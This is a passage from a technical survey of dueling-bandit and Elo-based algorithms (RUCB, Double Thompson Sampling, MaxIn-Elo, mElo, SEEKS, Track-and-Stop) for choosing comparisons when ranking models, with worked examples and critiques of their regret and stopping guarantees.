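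The guarantee requires a complete order of the entrants, strong transitivity, the triangle inequality and a value of T fixed in advance.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, tested how realistic a complete order is on 64 ways of ranking search results. More than 97% of subsets of any given size had a Condorcet winner. The chance of a complete order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because a single cycle anywhere in the subset destroys it. (In their later work on Copeland winners, Zoghi and colleagues were less optimistic about Condorcet winners too.)

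An earlier algorithm, Beat the Mean, relaxes strong transitivity by a factor γ, but its regret bound grows with γ⁷. In a preprint of the same paper, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) calculated that γ was 47.3 for the full set of 64 ranking functions, which multiplies the bound by about 500 billion.

Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB, assumes only a Condorcet winner and does not need T. It keeps an optimistic estimate of each entrant's chance of beating each other entrant. If i has won w of its n games against j by round t, the estimate is

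u(i, j) = w/n + √(α ln t / n)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the pair plays more games and grows slowly while the pair is idle. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true win rate lies above the estimate is roughly t^(−2α) at most. Summed over an endless run, these chances stay finite only if α is greater than ½, which is why the guarantee requires it. Each round has three steps:

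1. Put every entrant whose estimate is at least ½ against all the others into a pool of possible champions, and draw one at random.
2. Choose as challenger the entrant with the highest estimate against the champion. The champion's estimate against itself is always ½.
3. Play the game and record the result.

The algorithm uses optimistic estimates that favour the champion in the first step and its rivals in the second. It compares the champion with itself only when every rival's optimistic estimated chance of beating it is below ½.

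This example has six rounds on the matrix of A, B and C, with α = 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments. Each pair has already played 36 games. A leads B 23–13, A leads C 27–9 and B leads C 23–13, all close to the true rates.

| Round | B's wins against A | Estimate for B over A | C's wins against A | Estimate for C over A | Pool | Champion v. challenger | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
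| 109 | 13 of 36 | 0.619 | 9 of 36 | 0.508 | A, B, C | C v. A | A |
| 110 | 13 of 36 | 0.619 | 9 of 37 | 0.498 | A, B | B v. A | A |
| 111 | 13 of 37 | 0.606 | 9 of 37 | 0.498 | A, B | A v. B | B |
| 112 | 14 of 38 | 0.620 | 9 of 37 | 0.498 | A, B | A v. B | A |
| 113 | 14 of 39 | 0.608 | 9 of 37 | 0.499 | A, B | B v. A | A |
| 114 | 14 of 40 | 0.596 | 9 of 37 | 0.499 | A, B | A v. B | A |

In round 109 the draw makes C the champion. A's estimate against C is 1.008 and B's is 0.897, so A is the challenger. (An estimate can exceed 1 because the algorithm uses it only for ranking and for the test against ½.) A's win pushes C's estimate just below ½, and C leaves the pool. From then on the draw hardly matters, because B has the highest estimate against A and A has the highest against B. The next game is between A and B whichever of them is champion.

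C's estimate rises slowly while C isn't playing, because ln t keeps growing. In round 120 it reaches ½ again and C returns to the pool. B's estimate falls below ½ after about 140 games against A, and the algorithm then starts to compare A with itself. If the observed rates stay at their true values, A and B will have played about 360 games by round one million, A and C about 100, and B and C about 50. In nearly all of the other 999,500 rounds, the algorithm compares A with itself. A second million rounds would add only about 25 games between different entrants.

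The published version of RUCB adds a memory. An entrant that becomes the only possible champion is the presumed best, and the draw picks it half the time until it leaves the pool. Games that leave out the best entrant therefore cannot greatly outnumber games that include it. This reduces the regret bound from the order of K² ln T in the preprint to K ln T. Zoghi and colleagues call the result surprising because the win matrix has about K²/2 unknown entries. For a Condorcet winner with margin Δⱼ over entrant j and a largest margin of Δmax, the part of the bound that grows with T is

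ln T × Σ over losers j of 2α(Δⱼ + 4Δmax)/Δⱼ²

On the matrix of A, B and C, this comes to 81 ln T. After a million rounds, that is about 23 times the regret in the idealised run above.

The bound also has a constant part, which makes it useless for the settings that work best. The proof relies on the estimates being valid from some round onwards, and that round is

((4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ))^(1/(2α − 1))

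where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With three entrants, δ = 5% and α = 0.51, the exponent is 50 and the result is a number with 199 digits. With α = 1 it is 540. But α = 1 also makes the bonuses 40% larger, so the algorithm needs about twice as many games to put B below ½.

### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, replaces the optimistic bonus with a random draw. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity, samples a value from each distribution, and acts as though the samples were true. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, use it twice per round, once to choose each entrant.

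If i has beaten j w times and lost l times, the distribution of i's true win rate against j is Beta(w + 1, l + 1). Before any games this is flat between 0 and 1, and it narrows around the observed rate as results come in. A round goes as follows:

1. Compute the same upper bounds as RUCB, and keep the entrants that could still beat the largest number of others.
2. Sample a win rate for every pair. Among the entrants kept, the one that beats the most others in the sampled matrix is the first pick.
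3. Draw fresh samples of every other entrant's win rate against the first pick, and give the first pick a rate of exactly ½ against itself.
4. Leave out any entrant that has already clearly beaten the first pick, since another game between them would add little information. The highest remaining sample decides the second pick.

At the start of the RUCB example, B has 13 wins and 23 losses against A, so Double Thompson Sampling draws B's sample from Beta(14, 24), and the sample exceeds ½ about 4.9% of the time. C has 9 wins and 27 losses against A, and its sample exceeds ½ 0.13% of the time. A is therefore the first pick in about 95% of rounds, and in about 95% of those no rival's sample exceeds ½, so A is also the second pick. Double Thompson Sampling would already compare A with itself in nine rounds out of ten, while RUCB would still play A against B every time.

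Wu and Liu explain why the upper bounds are necessary with an example like the first section's table of X, Y and Z. One entrant beats every other 50.1% of the time, and a second loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest. The second usually beats more rivals in a sampled matrix, so the algorithm would keep choosing it without the bounds. The bounds eliminate the second entrant once it has played the first often enough, which takes about eight million games at a margin of 0.1 percentage points and α = 0.51. Wu and Liu found that this elimination seldom happens in practical settings.

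Double Thompson Sampling does not require a Condorcet winner. If no pair is exactly even, its regret, which Wu and Liu measure by how many others each chosen entrant beats, is at most of the order of K² ln T. If a Condorcet winner exists and each loser has a single strongest opponent, the bound improves to the order of K ln T + K² ln ln T. Leaving constants aside, with 20 entrants the K² ln ln T term is larger until T reaches about 10³⁹, far more comparisons than any realistic run.

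### Later improvements

*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) derives the least regret any consistently good algorithm can have on a given matrix with a Condorcet winner. The bound has the same form as the formula of Gharat and colleagues in the previous section, but with ln T in place of ln(1/δ) and each game weighted by its regret. For A and B it implies about 25 ln T games. RUCB's idealised run uses 26 ln T, so the algorithm can come much closer to the limit than its theorem proves.

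The 2021 edition of the survey, by Viktor Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, compares the guarantees of these algorithms and their successors. In the table, Δmin is the best entrant's smallest margin over any other entrant.

| Algorithm | Condition on the win matrix | Needs T in advance? | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter, pruned | Complete order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Yes | K ln T / Δmin |
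| RUCB | Condorcet winner | No | ln T × Σ 1/Δⱼ², plus K² |
| MergeRUCB | Condorcet winner, few even pairs | No | K ln T / (smallest margin of any uneven pair)² |
| RMED, fixed-horizon version | Condorcet winner | Yes | Matches the lower bound, including the constant |
| Winner Stays, weak regret | Condorcet winner | No | K²/Δmin², however large T is |

MergeRUCB removes RUCB's K² term by splitting the entrants into small batches, so that most pairs never meet, and merging the batches as entrants drop out. However, its regret bound depends on the smallest margin of any uneven pair, even one between two weak entrants. RMED, by Komiyama and colleagues, measures how strong the evidence so far is against each entrant being the Condorcet winner. Its fixed-horizon version has the best possible guarantee for very large T, but this does not show that it is the best choice for shorter runs. On five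 search-ranking functions with a Condorcet winner, Wu and Liu found that Double Thompson Sampling had lower regret than two other versions of RMED because it reached its long-run behaviour sooner.

Winner Stays, by Chen and Frazier, keeps the entrant with the most wins in one slot of each match-up and fills the other with challengers, so weak regret stops growing once the best entrant has established its lead.

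All these bounds assume that the win matrix never changes. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extends the analysis to matrices that an adversary may change in every round. A fixed matrix is a more reasonable assumption when the models' weights are frozen, but the matrix can still change if the people judging the models change their preferences.

### Why low regret is not enough for evaluation

Nearly all the rounds in the RUCB example compare A with itself, which adds no evidence. In an offline test, a developer can skip these comparisons and run only the roughly 500 games between different entrants, but still has to decide when to stop and what to report.

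RUCB has no stopping rule. Without a value of T its loop runs forever, and with one it returns the entrant that leads the most others in observed games, without an error probability. A developer might stop when A is the only possible champion, but at α = 0.51 the proof that the estimates are valid does not apply until the round number has 199 digits. Double Thompson Sampling gives no error probability for its choice either. Interleaved Filter finishes its search and names the wrong entrant with probability at most 1/T, but its regret target means it needs many games to reach that confidence. In the example with T = 10,000, it uses about 750 games to rule out B and C, while the previous section's table gives a leading-order count of 96 games at δ = 5%.

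These algorithms also estimate some ratings more precisely than others. After a million rounds of the idealised RUCB run, A and B have played 360 games, which gives B's rating gap to A a 95% margin of error of about ±37 Elo points. A and C have played 100 games, which gives C's gap to A a margin of about ±78. Dividing the same 510 games equally among the three pairs would give margins of about ±54 for B and ±61 for C, counting only games against A. In a larger pool, the weakest entrants would have the least precise ratings because they drop out soonest. That is acceptable when only the winner matters, but a leaderboard usually reports a rating for everyone.

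Busa-Fekete and colleagues add that the observed win rates may be biased, because the number of games a pair plays depends on its earlier results. An entrant that loses its first few games by bad luck plays fewer games afterwards, so its recorded win rate tends to stay too low.

RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling store a separate record for every pair, and neither uses an entrant's win over B to estimate its chances against C. MaxIn-Elo does this by fitting one rating per entrant, and it chooses match-ups from those ratings.

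## MaxIn-Elo: choosing matches for an Elo system

MaxIn-Elo, an algorithm by Yan and colleagues, takes its rule for choosing matches from an earlier algorithm, MaxInP, and its rating updates from work on ordinary bandits.

### MaxInP

*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) introduced MaxInP (Maximum-Informative-Pair) for problems such as recommendation, where the available items may change every round. Each item has d numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The probability that one item beats another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores, and the algorithm has to learn the d weights. A fixed pool of entrants fits this scheme if each entrant's only feature is its own identity. The weights are then the Bradley–Terry ratings in natural-logarithm units, or logits, and one logit equals 173.7 Elo points.

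After some random games, each round has four steps:

1. Refit the ratings to all past results by maximum likelihood.
2. Calculate the uncertainty of every pair, a number for how loosely the games so far determine the difference between the two ratings.
3. Keep entrant x as a possible winner if, for every other entrant y, x's rating minus y's rating plus γ times the pair's uncertainty is above zero.
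4. Play the two possible winners whose pair has the largest uncertainty.

A larger γ keeps more entrants in contention. The third step resembles RUCB's pool of possible champions, but RUCB then picks the challenger with the best optimistic chance of beating the champion, while MaxInP ignores which entrant in a pair looks stronger.

This choice of pair limits regret. Suppose the best entrant is still a possible winner. Any other possible winner's estimated rating is below the best entrant's by less than γ times the uncertainty for those two. Estimation error can add about the same amount, so the true gap is less than 2γ times that uncertainty. The pair that plays has the largest uncertainty, so the round's regret is at most 2γ times the uncertainty of that pair. After two entrants have played each other m times, their uncertainty is at most 1/√m, and the sum of these terms over T rounds grows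 like √T.

Saha and Gopalan prove that MaxInP's regret is at most of the order of d√T, apart from logarithms, however close the best two entrants are. The bounds in the previous section grow only with ln T, but most of them have the gap in the denominator. Detecting a gap of Δ takes regret of about 1/Δ, while the regret over T games can never exceed TΔ. The smaller of these two quantities is largest when Δ is 1/√T, the worst possible gap, and this gives the √T in the bound. Saha and Gopalan also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(dT). MaxInP's bound is larger than this by a factor of √d, or 10 for 100 entrants.

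Their theorem assumes that the squares of the weights sum to at most 1. This limits the gap between any two entrants to √2 logits, or 246 Elo points. The allowed range is narrower for a large pool, because every rating adds to the sum. A hundred entrants spread evenly over more than about 60 Elo points push the sum above 1. For a wider pool, the constant in the bound must be larger, because it is inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the win curve over the range of ratings.

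### Measuring uncertainty

MaxInP and MaxIn-Elo both compute uncertainty from a matrix V, which records who has played whom but not who won. Each diagonal entry is the number of games an entrant has played, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of games between two entrants. Suppose A has played 10 games against B and 10 against C, while B and C have met twice:

| V | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
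| A | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 12 | −2 |
| C | −10 | −2 | 12 |

V has no inverse, because each row sums to zero. Adding the same amount to every rating changes no prediction, so the games cannot determine the overall level. The usual remedy is to fix one rating, here C's, at zero and delete its row and column from V. The remaining block has rows (20, −10) and (−10, 12), and its inverse is 1/140 times the matrix with rows (12, 10) and (10, 20). The squared uncertainty of x and y is the xx entry of this inverse, plus the yy entry, minus twice the xy entry. For A and B that is (12 + 20 − 20)/140, or about 0.086. For a pair that includes C, it is the other entrant's diagonal entry.

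| Pair | Games played | Uncertainty from those games alone | Uncertainty from all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 0.316 | 0.293 |
| A and C | 10 | 0.316 | 0.293 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.707 | 0.378 |

The games B and C played against A cut the uncertainty between B and C nearly in half. The same uncertainties come from an electrical circuit in which each game is a one-ohm resistor between the two entrants who played it. The squared uncertainty between any two entrants is the resistance between them. Indirect routes through common opponents lower the resistance, and two entrants with no chain of games between them have infinite uncertainty.

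Now suppose the estimated ratings are 1600, 1500 and 1400, as in the first section's example, and γ is 2. B trails A by 0.576 logits and gets a bonus of 2 × 0.293 = 0.586, so it narrowly stays in contention. C trails A by 1.151 logits with the same bonus and drops out. B and C have the largest uncertainty, but only A and B are possible winners, so A and B play next. An eleventh game lowers their uncertainty to 0.281 and B's bonus to 0.562, so B drops out too if the ratings stay the same.

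Eleven games is very few, since ranking two entrants 100 points apart takes 75 games to leading order at δ = 5%. When two entrants are nearly even, the standard error of their estimated rating difference is about twice their uncertainty. So γ = 2 gives a trailing entrant a margin of only about one standard error, and a better entrant can easily fall outside it through bad luck.

### MaxIn-Elo step by step

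Yan and colleagues keep MaxInP's choice of pairs and replace the refit in every round with gradient steps. They adapted these steps from Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2020), in *An Efficient Algorithm For Generalized Linear Bandit*, who use them in a bandit that picks one option at a time and explores by Thompson sampling. MaxIn-Elo works as follows:

1. Play τ random pairs, and fit starting ratings to the results by maximum likelihood.
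2. Before each later game, compute the uncertainties from V, find the possible winners from the current ratings, and play the most uncertain pair among them. Add the game to V straight away.
3. After every τ games, change each entrant's rating by a step size times the sum of its surprises in that batch (S − E in the Elo update). All the expected scores come from the ratings at the start of the batch.
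4. If the new ratings have moved too far from the starting ratings, pull them back.
5. Average the ratings from all the batches so far, and use the averages to find the possible winners during the next batch.

The step size after batch j is η/j, so early batches move the ratings much more than late ones. With η = 1, the equivalent of Elo's K is 174 after the first batch and falls below 16 at the eleventh. This schedule suits entrants whose strength doesn't change. Yan and colleagues warn that the algorithm may not suit human players, whose strength varies with fatigue.

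MaxIn-Elo updates the ratings in batches because a single game gives little information about the ratings as a whole. Its likelihood depends only on the difference between two entrants' ratings and is flat in every other direction, but gradient steps converge quickly only if the function curves in all directions. A batch with varied games has that curvature. Batching also delays the effect of results. In the example above, B drops out after the eleventh game even if B wins it, because the ratings do not change until the batch ends. The update may then bring B back.

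Once only one possible winner remains, the algorithm plays it against itself, as RUCB does. The averages keep moving towards the latest ratings, though, so a rival can become a possible winner again.

The fourth step is a projection onto a ball of radius 2 logits around the starting ratings r̂, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared rating changes. The formula should be

projected r = r̂ + 2(r − r̂) / max{2, ‖r − r̂‖}

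The published formula has min where it should have max. With max, ratings at distance 5 move in to distance 2, and ratings at distance 1, which need no correction, stay where they are. With min, ratings at distance 5 stay where they are, and ratings at distance 1 move out to distance 2.

Ding and colleagues choose a radius of 2 because their first batch is large enough to put the starting estimate within 1 of the true ratings. The later maximum-likelihood estimates are also within 1 of the true ratings, so they lie within 2 of the starting estimate. A small first batch does not guarantee this. With 100 entrants, a typical error of 35 Elo points per entrant in the starting ratings is enough to put the true ratings on the edge of the ball.

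In their tests, Yan and colleagues set τ to 0.7 times the number of entrants, or 70 games for 100 entrants. Seventy games leave those entrants in at least 30 groups with no games between them, so a pure maximum-likelihood fit cannot compare one group with another. It needs at least as many games as entrants to give everyone a finite rating. Yan and colleagues fitted the ratings with the software library scikit-learn, whose logistic regression penalises large ratings by default. Such a penalty would make the starting ratings finite, but it would also largely determine them.

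### Time and memory

Yan and colleagues put MaxInP's running time at the order of nT² + n²T for n entrants and T games, and MaxIn-Elo's at n²T. The nT² term comes from refitting, because round t goes through t past games with n features each. The n²T term comes from updating the inverse of V and checking every pair. For 100 entrants and 10,000 games, the nT² term is 100 times the n²T term. MaxInP uses memory of the order of nT, while MaxIn-Elo uses n², which does not grow with the number of games.

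These figures assume that MaxInP stores each game separately, as it must when the items change every round. With fixed entrants, the likelihood depends only on how often each entrant has beaten each other one. For 100 entrants, a table of 9,900 win counts is enough for a refit, however many games they play, and takes no more space than V. Each pass of the fit goes through at most 4,950 pairs instead of 10,000 games. A refit still takes several passes where MaxIn-Elo takes one, but the computation per round no longer grows with T. MaxIn-Elo's saving also matters little when one game between two large programs takes far longer than a refit.

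MaxIn-Elo had lower regret than MaxInP on most of the games Yan and colleagues tested, despite its rougher ratings.

### Multidimensional Elo

Neither algorithm can represent a cycle, because both give each entrant a single rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a noisy rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every entrant wins half its games, so all three get the same Elo rating and Elo predicts 50% for every pairing.

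Copies of an entrant make this worse. If a second copy of C joins, B's rating rises because it beats both copies, and A's rating drops because it loses to both. After refitting, B is 72 points above the copies and A is 72 points below them. B leads A by 144 points, even though A beats B nine times in ten.

The remedy uses the log-odds of each pairing, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a 90% win rate. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds are rating differences, so they must sum to zero around any cycle, but here they sum to 6.6. Balduzzi and colleagues split the table of log-odds into ratings and a cyclic component. Each entrant's rating is its average log-odds against the whole pool, and the cyclic component is what the rating differences don't explain.

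Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, gives each entrant a rating r and also a vector of 2k numbers to capture the cycles. In the simplest version k is 1, the vector is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the log-odds that i beats j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

If the two vectors are drawn as arrows from a common point, their contribution to the log-odds that i beats j is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle from i's arrow to j's. Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it should. In the noisy rock-paper-scissors, the ratings are all zero and the arrows are 1.59 long and 120 degrees apart. Each entrant's log-odds against the opponent it usually beats are then 1.59² × sin 120°, or 2.2, which matches the 90% win rate. A larger k adds more planes like this one, which can represent more complicated cycles.

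Balduzzi and colleagues tried the simplest version on eight Go programs, seven of them variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three had formed a cycle:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

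Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and mElo gets all three right. But eight entrants have only 28 pairwise win rates, and mElo uses 24 numbers to fit them. The close fit shows that mElo can represent this cycle, but it is weak evidence about games that were not used in the fit.

mElo learns its vectors much as Elo learns its ratings. After a game, aᵢ changes by a step size times the surprise times bⱼ, and bᵢ changes by minus the step size times the surprise times aⱼ. Because the opponent's vector multiplies the change, vectors that all start at zero never move. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) shows that giving everyone the same non-zero vector also fails when k is above 1, and recommends independent random starts. Two runs on the same results can then end with different vectors, but this does no harm, because turning every arrow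 by the same angle changes no prediction.

The same feature can create a feedback loop in which short vectors cause small changes and stay short. In one simulation in the *Practical Guide*, a player wins 60% of games against another, and the step size is 0.9. The vectors shrink towards zero, so the prediction drifts to 50%. At that step size, this happens for any win rate between 50% and about 62%. The example is extreme because it leaves out the ordinary ratings, which would capture a simple 60% advantage. The step size is also large, and with a step of 0.1 the upper limit falls to about 51%. The proposed fix divides each change by the combined length of the two vectors. With this fix, the model roughly recovered the win matrix for three simulated players in an 80% cycle after about 1,000 games. The *Practical Guide* reports that mElo has routinely done worse than plain Elo in practice and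 suggests that this is probably largely due to incorrect updates and starting values.

### MaxIn-mElo

Yan and colleagues' MaxIn-mElo combines mElo with the same rule for choosing matches. It updates the vectors along with the ratings after each batch and adds the vectors' contribution to the test for possible winners. An entrant stays in contention only if its predicted log-odds against every other entrant, plus γ times the uncertainty, are above zero.

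This test can rule out every entrant in the cyclic games mElo was designed for. With ordinary ratings, the top-rated entrant always passes, but in a cycle every entrant loses to another. In the 90% rock-paper-scissors game, each entrant has log-odds of −2.2 against the one that beats it. With γ = 2, the bonus is 1.6 once every pair has met, and it shrinks with every further game. As the fitted vectors approach the true ones, all three entrants fail the test and the set of possible winners is empty. The published algorithm has no rule for choosing a pair when that happens.

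V also understates the uncertainty in MaxIn-mElo. The circuit calculation works because rating differences add up along a chain of opponents. Cyclic strengths do not add up this way, so games of A and B against C give little information about the cyclic part of A against B. In their tests, Yan and colleagues gave each entrant a vector of eight numbers. Under the conditions in the *Practical Guide*, results determine such a vector only if the entrant has at least nine different combinations of opponent and result. A first batch of 0.7 games per entrant gives each one 1.4 games on average, because every game has two entrants, and those that drop out early may get few more.

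Even with perfect predictions, MaxIn-mElo needs a definition of "best". Yan and colleagues define it by the rating r, which they also use to measure regret. Because r is an average over the pool, it works like a Borda score in log-odds, and copies of a player can distort it. In the example with two copies of C, B has the highest r, 95 Elo points above the copies, although A beats B 90% of the time.

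### The regret theorem

Yan and colleagues prove a regret bound for MaxIn-Elo but not for MaxIn-mElo. Write Δmax for the rating gap between the best and worst entrants. With probability at least 1 − 10/T, the theorem bounds regret by

τΔmax + (2 + τ) × g₁(T) × √(2nT ln((2τ + T)/n)) + 4g₂√(τT)

where g₂ is (τ/α)√(1 + ln(T/τ)), α sets the step size at 1/(αj) after batch j, and

g₁(T) = (1/(2c₁)) × √((n/2) ln(1 + 2T/n) + 2 ln T)

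Here c₁ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve at the rating difference between any two entrants, over all ratings within 1 logit of the true ones. Yan and colleagues summarise the bound as growing with √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, like MaxInP's.

The theorem has a condition on the gap Δ between the best entrant and the second best, which must satisfy

Δ > g₁(T) × C, where C = √(2nT ln((T + τ)/n))

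Both factors, g₁ and C, grow with T, so a longer run needs a larger gap. With 10 entrants and 10,000 games, g₁ is at least 2 × √(38.0 + 18.4), or 15.0, because the logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4. C is at least √(200,000 × 6.91), or 1,175. The best entrant must therefore lead the second-best by at least 17,700 logits, or about three million Elo points.

Even that lead would not be enough, because c₁ depends on the gap. It cannot exceed the slope of the logistic curve at Δ, which shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ) as the gap widens. Multiplying both sides of the condition by 2c₁ gives a left side of 2c₁Δ, which is at most 0.45 for any gap, and a right side of about 8,800 for 10 entrants and 10,000 games. The right side stays far above 0.45 for every pool and every run longer than one batch, so no gap satisfies the condition and the theorem never applies. The AAAI version and the longer version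 with proofs both contain this condition.

The required gap is so large because of a loose bound in the proofs. To keep the best entrant among the possible winners, Yan and colleagues need to bound the uncertainty of one pair at the start of a batch, but they use C, their bound on the sum of the uncertainties over the whole run. In the example, this replaces a number that is at most 1.4 with 1,175. Bounding the single uncertainty directly, using the batch size in the theorem, would cut the required gap to roughly 90 Elo points for 10 entrants.

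The proof would still have two other problems. It assumes that the games chosen in every round keep varying enough to provide evidence about all the ratings. Ding and colleagues make a similar assumption, which is reasonable for them because their options change every round. MaxIn-Elo has fixed entrants and drops most of them by design. Once only A and B can still win, every game is between those two and the assumption fails.

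The required batch size is also impractical. As written, the formula divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like V, and that eigenvalue is zero. Fixing one rating avoids this, but the formula still requires more than 36,000 games per batch for 10 entrants and T = 10,000, so the random first batch would be longer than the whole run. Yan and colleagues' rule of 0.7 games per entrant gives a batch of seven. The theorem also sets γ to 2g₁(t), which is about 30 by the end of such a run, while Yan and colleagues tested values from 0.2 to 2. With γ near 30, B would drop out only after well over 2,000 games against A, compared with 11 in the example above.

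MaxIn-Elo therefore has no proven regret guarantee, though it may work well in tests. MaxInP's theorem does not need a gap, and it applies to a fixed pool once one entrant's rating is set to zero. But its constants are large. For 10 entrants, 10,000 games and a 5% chance of failure, the regret bound is at least 30,000 logits, while the theorem's limit on the ratings already caps any algorithm's regret at about 14,000.

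## Algorithms that stop at a set level of confidence

A laboratory that has to pick one model for release needs an algorithm that stops and returns a winner with a bounded chance of error. RUCB, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxIn-Elo do not do this. Goldberger and Rudi divide an algorithm with this guarantee into three rules. The sampling rule picks the next pair from the results so far. The stopping rule determines after each result whether the evidence is sufficient. The decision rule then selects the best entrant or the top k. The algorithm is δ-correct if, on every win matrix it covers, it eventually stops and gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ.

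Many stopping rules stay valid whichever pairs the sampling rule picks, so a poor sampling rule wastes comparisons without making the answer less reliable. The stopping rule's repeated checks of the results are a harder problem.

### Why repeated looks cause errors

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if it is computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level at evenly spaced sample sizes, stopping as soon as one appears. The chance of falsely finding a difference is about 8% with two tests and about 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit. This happens because the observed win rate keeps fluctuating, and eventually the confidence interval around it excludes 50%.

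In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. Rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

One repair is to divide δ among all the looks that could ever happen. If look number t gets a share of 6δ/(π²t²), the shares add up to δ even over an endless run. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval around the observed win rate of

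±√(ln(π²t²/(3δ)) / (2t))

after t games. At δ = 5% this is ±35 percentage points after 50 games, compared with ±19 for a single look. After 1,000 games it is ±9.5 compared with ±4.3. Ren and colleagues use this interval in their algorithms. More refined intervals widen with ln ln t instead of ln t, which is where the double logarithms in the second section's bounds come from.

### Elimination: Active Ranking and SEEKS

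An elimination algorithm stops investigating each entrant as soon as its place is clear. Heckel and colleagues' Active Ranking algorithm does this with average win rates. In each round, every undecided entrant plays one game against a randomly drawn opponent. The algorithm places an entrant inside or outside the top k once the confidence interval for its win rate lies wholly above or below those of the entrants on the other side of the top-k boundary.

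In the first section's matrix, the average win rates of A, B and C are 70%, 50% and 30%. With the interval above and δ = 5% shared among the three, C's interval separates from A's after about 200 games each, and B's after about 950. The whole search takes about 2,100 games, although the leading-order minimum for this matrix is 96. The wide intervals account for much of the difference. The random draw adds to it, because A's average win rate is defined against the whole pool, so the algorithm must keep drawing C as an opponent after eliminating it. If the entrants are language models, whoever runs the search keeps paying for answers from models it has already rejected.

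SEEKS, by Ren and colleagues, replaces random opponents with a single pivot. Each round of SEEKS has three steps, as Goldberger and Rudi describe it:

1. Choose a pivot close to the current k-th best entrant.
2. Compare every undecided entrant with the pivot, and sort them into those clearly above it, those clearly below it and those too close to call.
3. Accept the first group into the top k, eliminate the second, and start a new round with the third.

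SEEKS stops once it has accepted k entrants or eliminated all but k.

Ren and colleagues sort the entrants by playing each one against a pivot, with a tolerance ε. An entrant plays until the confidence interval around its win rate is entirely above or below 50%, or until it has played (2/ε²) ln(4/δ) games. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this cap is 877 games, and an entrant that reaches it goes into the upper group if it has won more than 55% of its games, the lower group if it has won fewer than 45%, and the middle group otherwise.

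An algorithm that may return any k entrants within the tolerance needs little more than this routine. Suppose the pool has ten entrants, k is 3, and the algorithm draws the pivot at random. If five entrants land above the pivot, it continues searching among those five. If two land above and two in the middle, it returns the two above plus either of the two in the middle. If one lands above and one in the middle, it keeps both and searches the lower group for a third.

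Finding the exact top k requires a stricter test, because the pivot may be slightly weaker than the k-th best entrant, and an entrant outside the top k could then beat it. The routine therefore lets the algorithm require an entrant's win rate against the pivot to be above or below one half by an extra margin before it classifies that entrant.

Comparing entrants with a pivot avoids the dilution that makes average win rates take so many games to estimate. In the second section's example, where every entrant beats everyone ranked below it two times in three, an entrant's margin against a pivot is 0.167 regardless of pool size, and about 280 games are enough to place it above or below the pivot at δ = 5%.

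Algorithms that use a pivot need strong transitivity. In the first section's example, X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y always beats Z. If Z is the pivot, Y is clearly better than Z while X is too close to Z to separate, so an algorithm looking for the single best entrant accepts Y. If Y is the pivot, the algorithm eliminates Z and then accepts X after the closer contest between X and Y. The answer depends on the pivot, whereas Active Ranking looks for the Borda winner, here Y, whatever the win probabilities are.

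### Track-and-Stop

The second section calculated the best plan for a known win matrix, meaning the proportions of games that rule out the false alternatives fastest. Track-and-Stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann introduced for ordinary bandits in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, estimates the unknown quantities, calculates the best plan as if the estimates were true, and steers its sampling towards that plan. Gharat and colleagues adapted it to dueling bandits with a Condorcet winner. After one game for each pair, every round has four steps:

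1. Estimate the win matrix from the observed win rates.
2. Compute the best plan for the estimated matrix, and add its proportions to a running total for each pair.
3. If some pair has played fewer than √t games by round t, play the pair with the fewest. Otherwise, play the pair that is furthest behind its running total.
4. Stop if the evidence for one entrant exceeds a threshold.

The third step forces some exploration because the early estimates may be badly wrong. If entrant 1 loses its first few games to entrant 2 by bad luck, the plan treats entrant 2 as the winner. Without forced games, the algorithm would never correct an unlucky estimate for a pair outside the plan.

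Forced exploration takes few comparisons when there are only three pairs, but the number grows quickly as pairs are added. With 20 entrants there are 190 pairs, and an even schedule doesn't give every pair √t games until the total number of games, t, reaches about 190², or 36,000. Until then the algorithm plays the pairs in rotation, which is uniform sampling. The best possible plan for the second section's pool of twenty models took about 3,200 comparisons.

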